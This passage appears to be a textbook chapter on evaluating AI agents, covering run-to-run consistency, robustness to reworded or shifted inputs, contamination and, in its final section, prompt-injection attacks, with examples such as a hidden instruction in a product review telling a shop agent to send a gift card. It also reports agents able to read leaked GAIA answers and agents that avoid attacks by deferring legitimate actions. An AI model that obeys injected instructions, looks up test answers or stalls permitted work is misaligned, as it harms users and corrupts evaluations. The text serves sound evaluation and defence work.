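Rabanser and colleagues applied outcome consistency and eleven other measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and the 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users choose it.

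To test sensitivity to wording, they had GPT-4o write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One version of a question about Paris begins "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is". The score is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The checks they describe removed stray formatting and very short versions, but wouldn't catch a rewording that had lost a detail.

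In another test, software interrupted the agent's tool calls with faults such as timeouts and server errors. The stated fault rate is 20%, but the test is much gentler than that suggests, because the published pseudocode retries each interrupted call up to three times before the agent sees a fault. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time, and a fault reaches the agent on about 2% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would still meet a fault on roughly a third of its tasks. A further test changed the format of the data, for example by writing 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM.

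The team concludes that consistency remains low. On Princeton University's leaderboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Corrected for the comparison of runs with themselves, these scores mean that two runs of the same task agreed 72% to 92% of the time. That is low by the aviation standards the team draws on, though many uses could tolerate the upper end. The weakest agent on the leaderboard, with an accuracy of 16.7%, scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. An agent with three times its accuracy has the lowest consistency score, which is a good reason to report pass^k as well.

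Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the team attributes to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. Mikaelson and colleagues found the opposite across five generations of OpenAI models, where the larger versions answered more consistently. But their test was a single choice between a gamble and a sure payment, which leaves little room for different ways of reaching an answer.

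Most models did well on the tests with faults and changed formats, as expected if few faults got through. Scores on the rewording test differed more between models, ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording reduced performance slightly for most leading models on τ-bench but markedly for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that misreads a research question can start an entirely different search.

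After each task, the researchers also asked the agent how confident it was. Newer models gave better estimates of their overall success rate, but on GAIA they had not clearly improved at telling which answers were wrong. Rule violations in the customer service tasks became less common, and the most frequent was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The study has several limits. With 26 tasks, the standard error on a score of 80% is nearly 8 points if the tasks stand for a wider population. Each benchmark used a single set of software around the model, and another might produce a different profile. A language model judged the safety violations. The team also warns that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are when developers use a higher temperature to get the best accuracy. The reasoning models ran at their default settings, so comparisons between them and the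 others mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of temperature. (The leaderboard's overall reliability index, which averages consistency with other qualities, raises separate problems.)

An audit for the final version found that agents could access GAIA's answers in a file stored with each task and on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked both routes. The leak could have distorted measured consistency as well as accuracy, since an agent that looks up the answer on every run will be consistently correct.

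### Whether inconsistency should lower a score

Random variation makes a single run unreliable, but it doesn't bias the average of many runs, so that average needs no discount for it.

Psychometrics has a standard correction for noisy scores, known as Kelley's formula after the psychologist Truman Kelley:

estimated true score = rX + (1 − r)M

X is the observed score, M is the group's average and r is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. A score far above the average probably reflects some good luck, and one far below it some bad luck, so the formula moves both towards the average. If a group of leading agents averages 80% and the reliability is 0.5, an agent that scores 84% gets an estimate of 82%, and one that scores 76% gets 78%. The group's average doesn't change.

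When scores are noisy, Kelley's formula raises the estimate for every agent below the group average, so it is not a discount. It is useful when an evaluator has only one run per agent and wants the best guess at each agent's true score. The correction shrinks with more runs. If the errors are independent from run to run, averaging five runs raises the reliability in this example from 0.5 to 0.83, and the two estimates become 83.3% and 76.7%. The result also depends on the choice of group, so grouping a strong new model with old ones lowers its estimate.

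The r in this calculation must describe differences between agents, whereas the intraclass correlation that Mustahsan and colleagues report describes differences between tasks for one agent. That correlation could improve an estimate of how often the agent solves a particular task, but it can't correct the agent's overall score.

Discounting a score makes sense when the use requires repeated success. Suppose the shop has an agent reconcile its stock records every night, and one bad night ruins the weekly report. The relevant figure is pass^7, which is still 80% for the steady agent but only 21% for the erratic one. The number of nights determines the size of the discount, so nobody has to choose it.

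But pass^k applies only to repetitions of the same task. If a job consists of five different tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, and all five must succeed, the steady agent and the erratic one each complete the job about a third of the time. The steady agent usually fails because the five tasks include at least one of the 23 that it never solves. And if each of the shop's customers cares only about their own single request, the right value of k is 1 and the score needs no deduction for inconsistency.

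### Changes from day to day

Runs made on the same afternoon can't show whether a model will behave the same way next month, because the company hosting it can alter it after release, sometimes without renaming it. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 short everyday tests once a day on models from seven companies. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, scores changed enough from day to day that the three best models often swapped places. In a trial in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's results seemed to worsen within days, around the time that OpenAI reported changes to the model.

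With one run a day, it is hard to tell whether a model has changed or its score has varied by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tests, its daily score has a standard deviation of 4 points even when the model stays the same. The difference between two days' scores has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a 6-point fall could easily be chance. Averaging five runs each day reduces the standard deviation of that difference to 2.5 points, and a 6-point fall is then worth investigating.

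A model's accuracy can change sharply within months. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. The shop should date its scores and repeat part of the test regularly, particularly when the provider announces an update.

### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For an average score, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance as

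B/n + W/(nT)

where B is the variance between tasks, W is the variance between runs of the same task, n is the number of tasks and T is the number of runs of each. Extra runs shrink only the W term, while extra tasks shrink both. With 400 runs to spend and B five times as large as W, running 100 tasks four times gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks forty times.

Once the evaluator has used every task, each extra run still reduces the standard error, but by less than the one before. For the mixed agent, B is 0.06 and W is 0.10. One run of the shop's 115 tasks gives a standard error of 3.7 points, five runs reduce it to 2.6, and no number of runs could take it below 2.3. If the evaluator cares only about these 115 tasks and not about similar ones, the B term disappears, and five runs reduce the standard error from 2.9 points to 1.3.

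The same paper also gives a simpler formula for the standard error that treats every run as independent. This suits the erratic agent, but for the steady agent it would count five runs of 115 tasks as 575 observations and reduce the standard error from 3.7 points to 1.7, even though the repeat runs added no information.

Wiedmann and colleagues needed about five runs to compare configurations reliably in their experiments. Mustahsan and colleagues reported that estimates of the intraclass correlation stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks but took at least 32 on complex ones. Estimating pass^k requires at least k runs of each task, or a statistical model that extrapolates from fewer, but a model can't make up for having too few tasks. With 30 tasks and five runs of each, Tironi and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for k = 60 that were 25 to 30 points wide.

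Five runs provide very little information about any single task. An agent with a 55% chance of success will succeed in all five about one time in twenty, so a perfect row in the grid is weak evidence that the agent can be trusted with that task. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate on one task is above 90%, the evaluator needs 29 successes in a row.

The shop could reasonably start with five runs of every task. At the prices Yao and colleagues paid in 2024, about 61 cents per run including the simulated customer, that would cost around $350. It could then spend the rest of its budget on 29 or more runs of each of the few tasks where a mistake would mean paying out money it can't recover.

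## Measuring the loss on unfamiliar inputs

To see how an agent performs when customers use their own words, the evaluator has to change the tasks, run the agent again and compare the scores, because repeating the original tasks doesn't test this. The comparison is fair only if the changed tasks are as hard as the originals and still have a correct outcome.

An evaluator can estimate the effect of some shifts from existing test results, without running new tasks. Suppose the agent solves 90% of simple returns and 60% of requests that combine a return with an exchange. If two thirds of the test tasks are simple, it scores 80%. If only one third of the shop's real requests are simple, its expected score there is 70%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, calls this covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the system does as well on each kind as before.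 Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, such as a rise after Christmas in the share of requests that the shop should refuse. The evaluator can adjust the score for label shift in the same way if they know the agent's success rate for each outcome.

Concept drift is more serious because the right response to the same input changes. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the agent should refuse some requests that it used to grant, and reweighting old results can't show whether it will. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of request that the test never included.

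### Building a changed test

The table lists five changes, roughly in order of their distance from the original test.

| Change | Example in the shop | How to build the test | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording or format | "Send the flask back" | Have people or a language model reword each request, or add typos by program | Ask reviewers whether both versions request the same thing |
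| New numbers | The pet bed costs more | Turn the task into a template and draw new prices | Recalculate the answer, and keep the steps and the size of the numbers similar |
| Different interface | Customers type into a website | Send the same requests through both channels at the same time | Grade both sets of replies by the same rules |
| Later data | Next year's requests | Repeat the original collection procedure | Have people attempt the old and new tasks |
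| New field | Airline bookings | Write tasks and policies with specialists | Have other specialists confirm the answers and compare the difficulty |

Faulty tasks can lower an agent's score just as a real weakness would. *SAGE* (2026) manually checked 350 machine-generated question variants and found that 86.6% met their intended constraints. A variant can break a constraint and still have a correct answer key, but if every violation made the key wrong, a perfect model would lose about 13 points.

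Human performance is a good measure of a test set's difficulty. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares 204 image classifiers on a standard test set and on newer ones, including a close reproduction of the original. It cites evidence that people do about equally well on the original and the reproduction, so the classifiers' lower scores on the reproduction aren't simply due to harder images.

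In the same study, robustness to images that researchers had altered, for example with blur or noise, was at best a weak guide to robustness on unmodified images from new sources. Performance on messages with typos inserted by a program may be a similarly poor guide to performance on real customer messages, so the shop should include some real ones in its test.

### New wording

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) gave nine open models the same questions with ten different sets of instructions, none designed to cause failure. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points. The team excluded one prompt from this range to avoid exaggerating the gap. That prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter and sharply lowered accuracy, perhaps because it made the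 model less likely to work through the question. A business that wants one-letter answers would still see that drop in accuracy.

The order of the answer choices mattered too. When the team moved the correct answers to a different letter, the lead of Llama-3.1 405B over the smaller Llama-3.1 70B ranged from one point to twelve.

The same study shows why the evaluator must rerun the original wording. With the prompt fixed and some randomness turned on, two runs of Llama-3.1 405B gave the same answer to an MMLU-Pro question only 83.3% of the time. If two different wordings agreed 80% of the time under those settings, most of the 20% disagreement would have occurred without any rewording.

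*SCORE* changes the instructions around a question, but Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions themselves in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave the originals and paraphrases to 34 models. On average, a model's answer varied across the six versions for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, 28 models scored higher with the original wording than with the paraphrases, five scored about the same and one scored lower.

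Those counts give the direction of the effect but not its size. With thousands of questions, the score hardly depends on which paraphrases the evaluator draws, so a loss of less than a point can put a model among the 28. The authors also acknowledge that the paraphrases need further manual checking.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) screened their paraphrases more carefully. They rejected any that shared too many words with the original, then used a language model and a separate classifier to check that both versions meant the same thing. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98% asked the same question, depending on the dataset. The team then tested 13 models on questions that required a written answer rather than multiple choice.

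Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, and never by more than 7.3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Results on individual questions varied much more. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, one small model's most frequent result across the paraphrases differed from its original result on 23% of questions. Its overall accuracy was exactly the same because the gains and losses cancelled out.

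The GSM8K losses are suspiciously uniform. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, even though their original scores ranged from 63% to 95%. If the models were misreading unfamiliar wording, the stronger ones should have lost less. A small share of faulty paraphrases would lower every model's score by a few points, and the human review doesn't rule that out. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter screening didn't change their conclusions, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain the whole loss, but the true loss may be smaller than the measured one.

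Newer models are still sensitive to small changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos, split words and similar damage lowered Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. These figures are for the most damaging change of each type, so a typical customer's typo would have a smaller effect. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Faulty questions are unlikely to explain these drops, because reviewers found that 99.8% of the altered questions they judged had kept all the crucial information.

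Reasoning may not solve the problem. When Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three kinds of word-level damage fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard typos harmed GPT-5.4 more in thinking mode, where it lost an average of 14.7 points on samples of 100 questions.

The two larger studies suggest that rewording is unlikely to reverse a large gap between two models but can easily reverse a small one. Lunardi and colleagues found rankings almost unchanged across 34 models, whose average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so a few swaps between neighbours barely affected the overall order. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases, but this figure counts any swap among the six.

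### New numbers and missing information

An evaluator can turn Mei Davis's task into a template and draw new prices. Some prices will make the exchange the better choice, so a program must recalculate the correct booking as well as the two amounts she wants to hear. The new numbers should also be about as easy to work with as the originals. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) describes earlier benchmarks of this kind. GSM-Hard enlarges the numbers in grade-school problems, which makes the arithmetic harder, so a lower score can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone. GSM-Symbolic generates problems from templates, and its creators found that adding one clause that only seemed relevant could cut accuracy by up to 65%.

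Golsefid expanded 100 of these problems into 4,473 tests, with up to five levels of severity for each kind of change, and looked for the level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its starting value. The stronger models coped well with rewording, typos and new formatting. All four models fell below that threshold when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, and all did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem. With graded severity, the shop can see how much disturbance an agent can take, which a single loss figure doesn't show. But for most kinds of change, the levels measure how many characters changed, and changing one word can make a problem much harder.

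An agent also depends on policies, earlier messages and descriptions of its tools, and any of these can be incomplete or wrong. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered each of these, as well as the user's request, by removing information, adding irrelevant information or inserting errors. They tested ten recent models on 25 professional tasks, from fields such as banking and law, and 25 tasks that involved using ordinary software.

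Every model scored lower on the changed inputs. The average loss was 22% of the original score on the professional tasks and 26% on the software tasks. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both started at 64.0, but one fell to 54.1 and the other to 36.4.

These scores are imprecise because there are so few tasks. A score of 64% on 25 tasks has a standard error of almost 10 points if the tasks are treated as a sample from a wider population. Some of the changes made the tasks harder as well as unfamiliar. The most damaging change to the software tasks removed information from the user's request, so the agent had to ask for it before it could succeed. The shop should still test requests with missing details, because customers often forget to give an order number.

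### The same questions through a chat website

Evaluators usually send questions through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, while most people use a chat website or app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent each question on nine benchmarks five times through each channel. They sent paired requests within seconds of each other, using a new chat each time with memory turned off. They reviewed 1,280 graded answers by hand and agreed with the automatic grade on 98.7% of them.

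Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. The gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking was 4.6 points, about the same as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API. It was 19 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

Answers were also less consistent on the websites. The table shows test-retest agreement, which is how often two runs on the same question were both right or both wrong.

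| System | Difference (points) | Website | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7 | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 1.1 | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.6 | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 3.9 | 91.2% | 95.0% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 5.6 | 90.9% | 96.5% |

All seven differences are statistically significant, but only the two ChatGPT systems lost more than two points. Even the lowest figure, 90.9%, is near the top of the 72% to 92% range that the Princeton results imply for agents, whose tasks involve many more steps.

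Chat websites add hidden instructions to each conversation. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of these instructions to their API requests, agreement dropped to near the websites' level, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. They couldn't confirm that a website and an API with the same model name were running the same model. This uncertainty matters much more to a researcher looking for the cause of the gap than to the shop, which should test its agent through the website its customers will use.

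### Questions the model saw in training

A drop in score on new questions may mean that the old score was too high. Models learn from huge collections of text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. This is called contamination. One way to detect it, which Stanford AIMS Lab recommends, is to compare questions from before the end of a model's training data with questions written afterwards, which the model can't have memorised. Suppose the evaluator rewords both sets and gets these results:

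| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from before the cutoff | 80% | 73% |
| Tasks from after the cutoff | 72% | 71% |

If the two sets are equally hard, rewording lowers the agent's score by only about one point, and the seven-point loss on the older tasks comes mostly from memorised wording. The evaluator should start from 72% and subtract one point for rewording. Attributing the whole fall from 80% to 71% to rewording would overstate its effect, because memorisation inflated the 80% score.

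The assumption that both sets are equally difficult needs to be checked separately, preferably by having people attempt both. Rewording alone can't fully test for contamination, because a model that has memorised the facts of a problem may recognise it in any wording. In the example, scores on the older tasks are still two points higher after rewording.

Direct evidence on the size of this effect is limited. Lunardi and colleagues suspected contamination because models tended to lose accuracy on paraphrases more often for older benchmarks. But the correlation was only −0.33 across six benchmarks, and a sample that small needs a correlation of more than about 0.8 in magnitude for statistical significance. Golsefid cites retests that controlled for contamination, in which part of the drop in mathematics scores was attributed to memorisation.

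### Later data, new places and the trend line

An image model's score on familiar data often predicts its score on new data, which is useful because collecting later data or data from a new field is expensive. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on both familiar and new data. When they plotted each model's new score against its old one, the points usually fell close to a straight line. Nearly every model was less accurate on the new data, but the models that did better on the familiar data also did better on the new data.

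The fit is closest when the axes stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. On satellite images taken several years after the training images, the old score explained 98% of the variation in the new one. For animal photographs from cameras in new locations, it explained 88% among models already trained on a large general image collection, but only 54% among the others.

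The pattern failed badly for tissue samples from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals were anywhere from 95% to about 50% accurate on the new hospital's samples, and 50% is no better than guessing. The difference came largely from variations in staining and photography that a person might consider minor. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the pattern can even reverse when enough training labels are wrong, so that models that do better on the old data do worse on the new data.

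The trend is less dependable for language models and varies with the kind of change. Scores on original and paraphrased questions rise together, but Wang and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.52 between API and website scores. The correlation was 0.96 on a benchmark where systems scored from 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on MMLU, where they scored between 92% and 96%. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the models that lost least on professional tasks were often not the ones that lost least on software tasks. The shop can use a trend to choose which agents to test, but not as a substitute for testing them.

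### Losing points but beating the trend

If accuracy normally falls on new data, a researcher may want to know whether a model fell by less than expected. Taori and colleagues call the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = score on new data − score the trend predicts from the old data

Suppose the evaluator has tested many customer service agents and found that rewording the tasks halves the odds of success. The steady agent scores 80% on the original tasks, or odds of 4 to 1, so the trend predicts odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7%, on the reworded ones. It scores 70%, which is 10 points below its original score but 3.3 points above the prediction, so its effective robustness is +3.3 points.

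A rival agent scores 90% on the original tasks, or odds of 9 to 1. On the new data, the trend predicts odds of 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%, but the agent scores 80%, so its effective robustness is −1.8 points. It has also lost 10 points. The shop should still choose the rival, because it serves 80% of customers who use their own words and the steady agent serves only 70%. A user needs the score on the new data. Researchers use effective robustness to check whether a training method improved robustness or only raised accuracy in general.

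Few methods pass that test. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. On one group of shifts, the best model trained this way beat the trend by 2.1 points, while a model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below it. Variety seems to matter more than size. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), training on more data from the same sources moves a model along the trend line but not above it.

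Effective robustness is harder to interpret for commercial language models. Using the trend as a baseline assumes that the old test is equally familiar to every model, and *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) examines cases where it isn't. If a company doesn't disclose its training data, evaluators can only guess whether the assumption holds. A model that has memorised the old test will fall below the trend even if it handles new inputs as well as its competitors.

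### Robustness near the top of a benchmark

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring robustness, because models become robust on their own as they master a task. They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, with 24 versions of each example that varied the wording or settings or added noise. A model counted as robust on an example only if all 24 of its answers matched. Accuracy explained 92% of the variation in robustness. On one dataset of film reviews, where every model was at least 95% accurate, the models were robust on 81% to 94% of examples.

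Some of this relationship is arithmetic. The accuracy figure is an average over the same 24 versions, so a model that averages 97% makes few errors that could cause disagreement. The paper responds that the models were far more consistent than chance would predict, but its calculation of chance assumes that every example is equally hard. The steady agent, which always solves the same 92 tasks, would easily exceed that chance level simply because its tasks differ in difficulty.

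Other results support a weaker version of the claim. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, although the overall link between capability and robustness was not statistically significant. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest original score on the professional tasks, fell from 88.0 to 47.0. Even among Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' models, two whose accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions differed by one point were robust on 78% and 56% of the questions.

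A very high score on requests like the shop's own is therefore good evidence that rewording them will lower the score only slightly on average. It doesn't show how well the model will handle missing information or a new interface. On difficult tasks, where buyers most need help choosing between models, scores get this high too late to help them choose.

### Losses that come from the grading

A model can also give the right answer in a form the grader doesn't recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 sets of instructions, and graded most answers in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without reading its reply. The other uses a language model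 to judge whether the reply matches the correct answer.

The grading method had a large effect on the results. With the traditional method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Human graders largely agreed with the judge, so relying on the traditional method would have greatly exaggerated the loss.

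But individual answers can change even when the average is stable. When people graded Gemma-2's replies to 50 of those science questions, 14% of the questions got a mixture of right and wrong replies across the 12 prompts. On a set of very hard science questions, 48% did. Faghih and colleagues also found fairly steady averages and unstable individual answers, without using multiple-choice scoring. Nalbandyan and colleagues graded the models' written replies instead of comparing probabilities and still found differences of up to 15 points, though their program may have failed to recognise some correct answers.

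The objection is therefore mostly right about large swings in average scores under rigid grading, but it doesn't explain why models get individual questions right in one wording and wrong in another. It also doesn't cover rewritten questions, because Hua and colleagues changed only the instructions around the questions.

An evaluator can measure how much of a loss comes from grading errors by having a person review a sample of failures from the original and the changed tests. τ-bench also needs this check because its grading program looks for exact figures in the agent's messages. An agent that books the right return but tells the customer she will save "about 54 dollars" fails the task.

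## Measuring the loss under attack

The loss under attack depends on what the attacker knows and how hard he tries. A reworded test is the same for every agent, but an attacker who fails can change his message and try again. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the report published with the model) shows how much this can matter for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read as it works, such as an email. In one test, which used attacks that people had devised in public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time on coding tasks. In another, an automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios made 200 attempts at each and succeeded at least once in 31 of them.

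Both results are for the same model, without the extra protection against injection that Anthropic adds to many of its products. They differ in the coding tasks, but also in the attacker's preparation and number of attempts. A score under attack can't be interpreted unless the evaluator also states the attack budget, which is what the attacker may know, change and spend.

### Setting the attack budget

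For the shop's returns agent, the budget might look like this:

| What to fix | Choice for the returns agent |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The attacker has read the returns policy but not the agent's instructions, and sees only its replies |
| Permitted changes | He can write anything in a chat or a product review, but can't edit the order database |
| Attempts | He gets 40 chats and can adapt each one to the last reply |
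| Failure | The agent pays a refund it shouldn't, or fails to complete an honest customer's return |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. The attacker may see its internal workings, only the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, or only the finished text. What the attacker knows about the victim can also matter, though sometimes only slightly. In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), using the correct names of the user and the model raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 45.8% to 47.7%. Getting the user's name wrong cut it to 23.2%.

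The attacker must be limited to changes that leave the task possible. If the attacker could delete Mei Davis's order, no agent could book her return, and we would learn nothing about the agent from its failure.

Evaluators disagree about how much effort to allow an attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They don't count a defence as secure if a day on a cluster of rented processors can break it. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt test deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting and risk detection each time they try. The shop should base its limit on what an attacker could gain in total, because a day of computing could be worthwhile for a trick that works on every order, though not for stealing one water bottle.

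### Failing the task and serving the attacker

Suppose Mei Davis asks to return her bottle, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in a product review telling the shop's agent to send them a gift card. The agent might book the return, send the gift card, do both, or do neither. Mei's task fails only if the agent doesn't book the return, so only that failure directly lowers a capability score. Sending the gift card is a safety failure, which the shop can limit with a separate pass mark.

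AgentDojo measures both. It has 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software, which Debenedetti and colleagues paired with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to his own account. Programs inspect the agent's output and the state of the software afterwards to see who got what they wanted. The benchmark reports three figures:

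- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks, which is its raw score.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent still solves the user's task, which is a stressed score.
- Targeted attack success is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

The first two rows below are original results from 2024, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints. The others come from *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), which also used DTap, a newer benchmark in which an automated attacker produces the attacks. None of the agents had extra defences.

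| Agent and test | User's task solved, no attack | User's task solved, under attack | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, AgentDojo | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1, AgentDojo | 86.0% | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 88.7% | 87.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4, DTap travel | 91.4% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4, DTap customer service | 94.4% | 100.0% | 40.6% |

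Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o each solved about half of the tasks under attack, but attackers succeeded four times as often against GPT-4o. In the customer service test, the result was more extreme: GPT-5.4 completed every customer's task but also did what the attacker wanted in two runs out of five. A capability score adjusted for attacks would show no loss, so the shop needs a separate limit on attacker success.

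For GPT-4.1, the two percentages under attack add up to 120.7%, so at least 20.7% of runs must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as solving the user's task without harmful side effects, which would exclude such runs, but Du and colleagues evidently count them. An evaluator should say which definition applies, because GPT-4.1 could have scored at most 37.5% under the stricter one.

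The DTap rows need more caution because the attacked tasks were probably different from the ordinary ones. On a group of macOS tasks, GPT-5.4's score rose from 36.7% without attacks to 67.9% with them, and attacks are unlikely to have helped that much. The 38-point gap on travel tasks may therefore partly reflect a difference in difficulty. To measure the loss from an attack, the evaluator must run the same tasks with and without it.

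Task completion rates don't reliably reveal successful attacks either, because a careful attacker wants the user's task to finish normally. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes an attack designed to escape the user's notice. On Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded about as often as an existing attack, while the agent completed 11.4 percentage points more of its users' tasks.

### Agents that resist by doing nothing

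An agent can also resist attacks by doing very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the model often put off financial actions when the request was vague. A weak agent may be unable to do what the attacker asks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's check for this, in which the evaluator gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request and sees whether it can carry it out.

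Defences can have the same effect. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a filter for suspicious text cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but also cut the share of tasks the agent solved without an attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. How much task completion falls depends on the defence. In a small test in *CT0* (2026), an unguarded agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 cases. One guard reduced those figures to 13 and 4, while another reduced them to 22 and 2. The evaluator should measure the raw score with the same safeguards as the score under attack, because otherwise the raw score describes an agent that the shop won't use.

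Ignoring suspicious text isn't always right. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, from the University of Illinois, gives the example of translating product reviews, one of which contains a planted instruction. A model that leaves the instruction out is secure by the usual measure, but its translation is incomplete.

### Why stronger attacks can only lower the score

The worst-case score is the share of tasks an agent solves under every attack the budget allows. Nobody can run every such attack, so an evaluator runs some of them and counts the tasks that survive them all. An untested attack might break a surviving task, but it can't repair one that another attack has already broken. Therefore

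worst-case score ≤ share of tasks that survive every attack tested

Suppose the evaluator tries three attacks on the steady agent, which solves 80% of tasks when nobody attacks:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Attack A | 70% |
| Attack B | 60% |
| Attack C | 65% |
| Average of the three | 65% |
| All three | 40% |

The agent withstands all three attacks on only 40% of tasks because different attacks make it fail different tasks. A fourth attack might lower that figure to 30% or leave it at 40%, but can't raise it. Adding a weak attack would, however, raise the average success rate across attacks.

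Random failures complicate this count. Even if all three messages were harmless, the erratic agent would succeed in all three runs on only 51% of tasks (0.8^3). The evaluator should therefore run the unattacked tasks the same number of times and attribute only the additional failures to the attacks. Sampling error also affects the measured score, so the inequality holds exactly only for the tasks and runs in the test.

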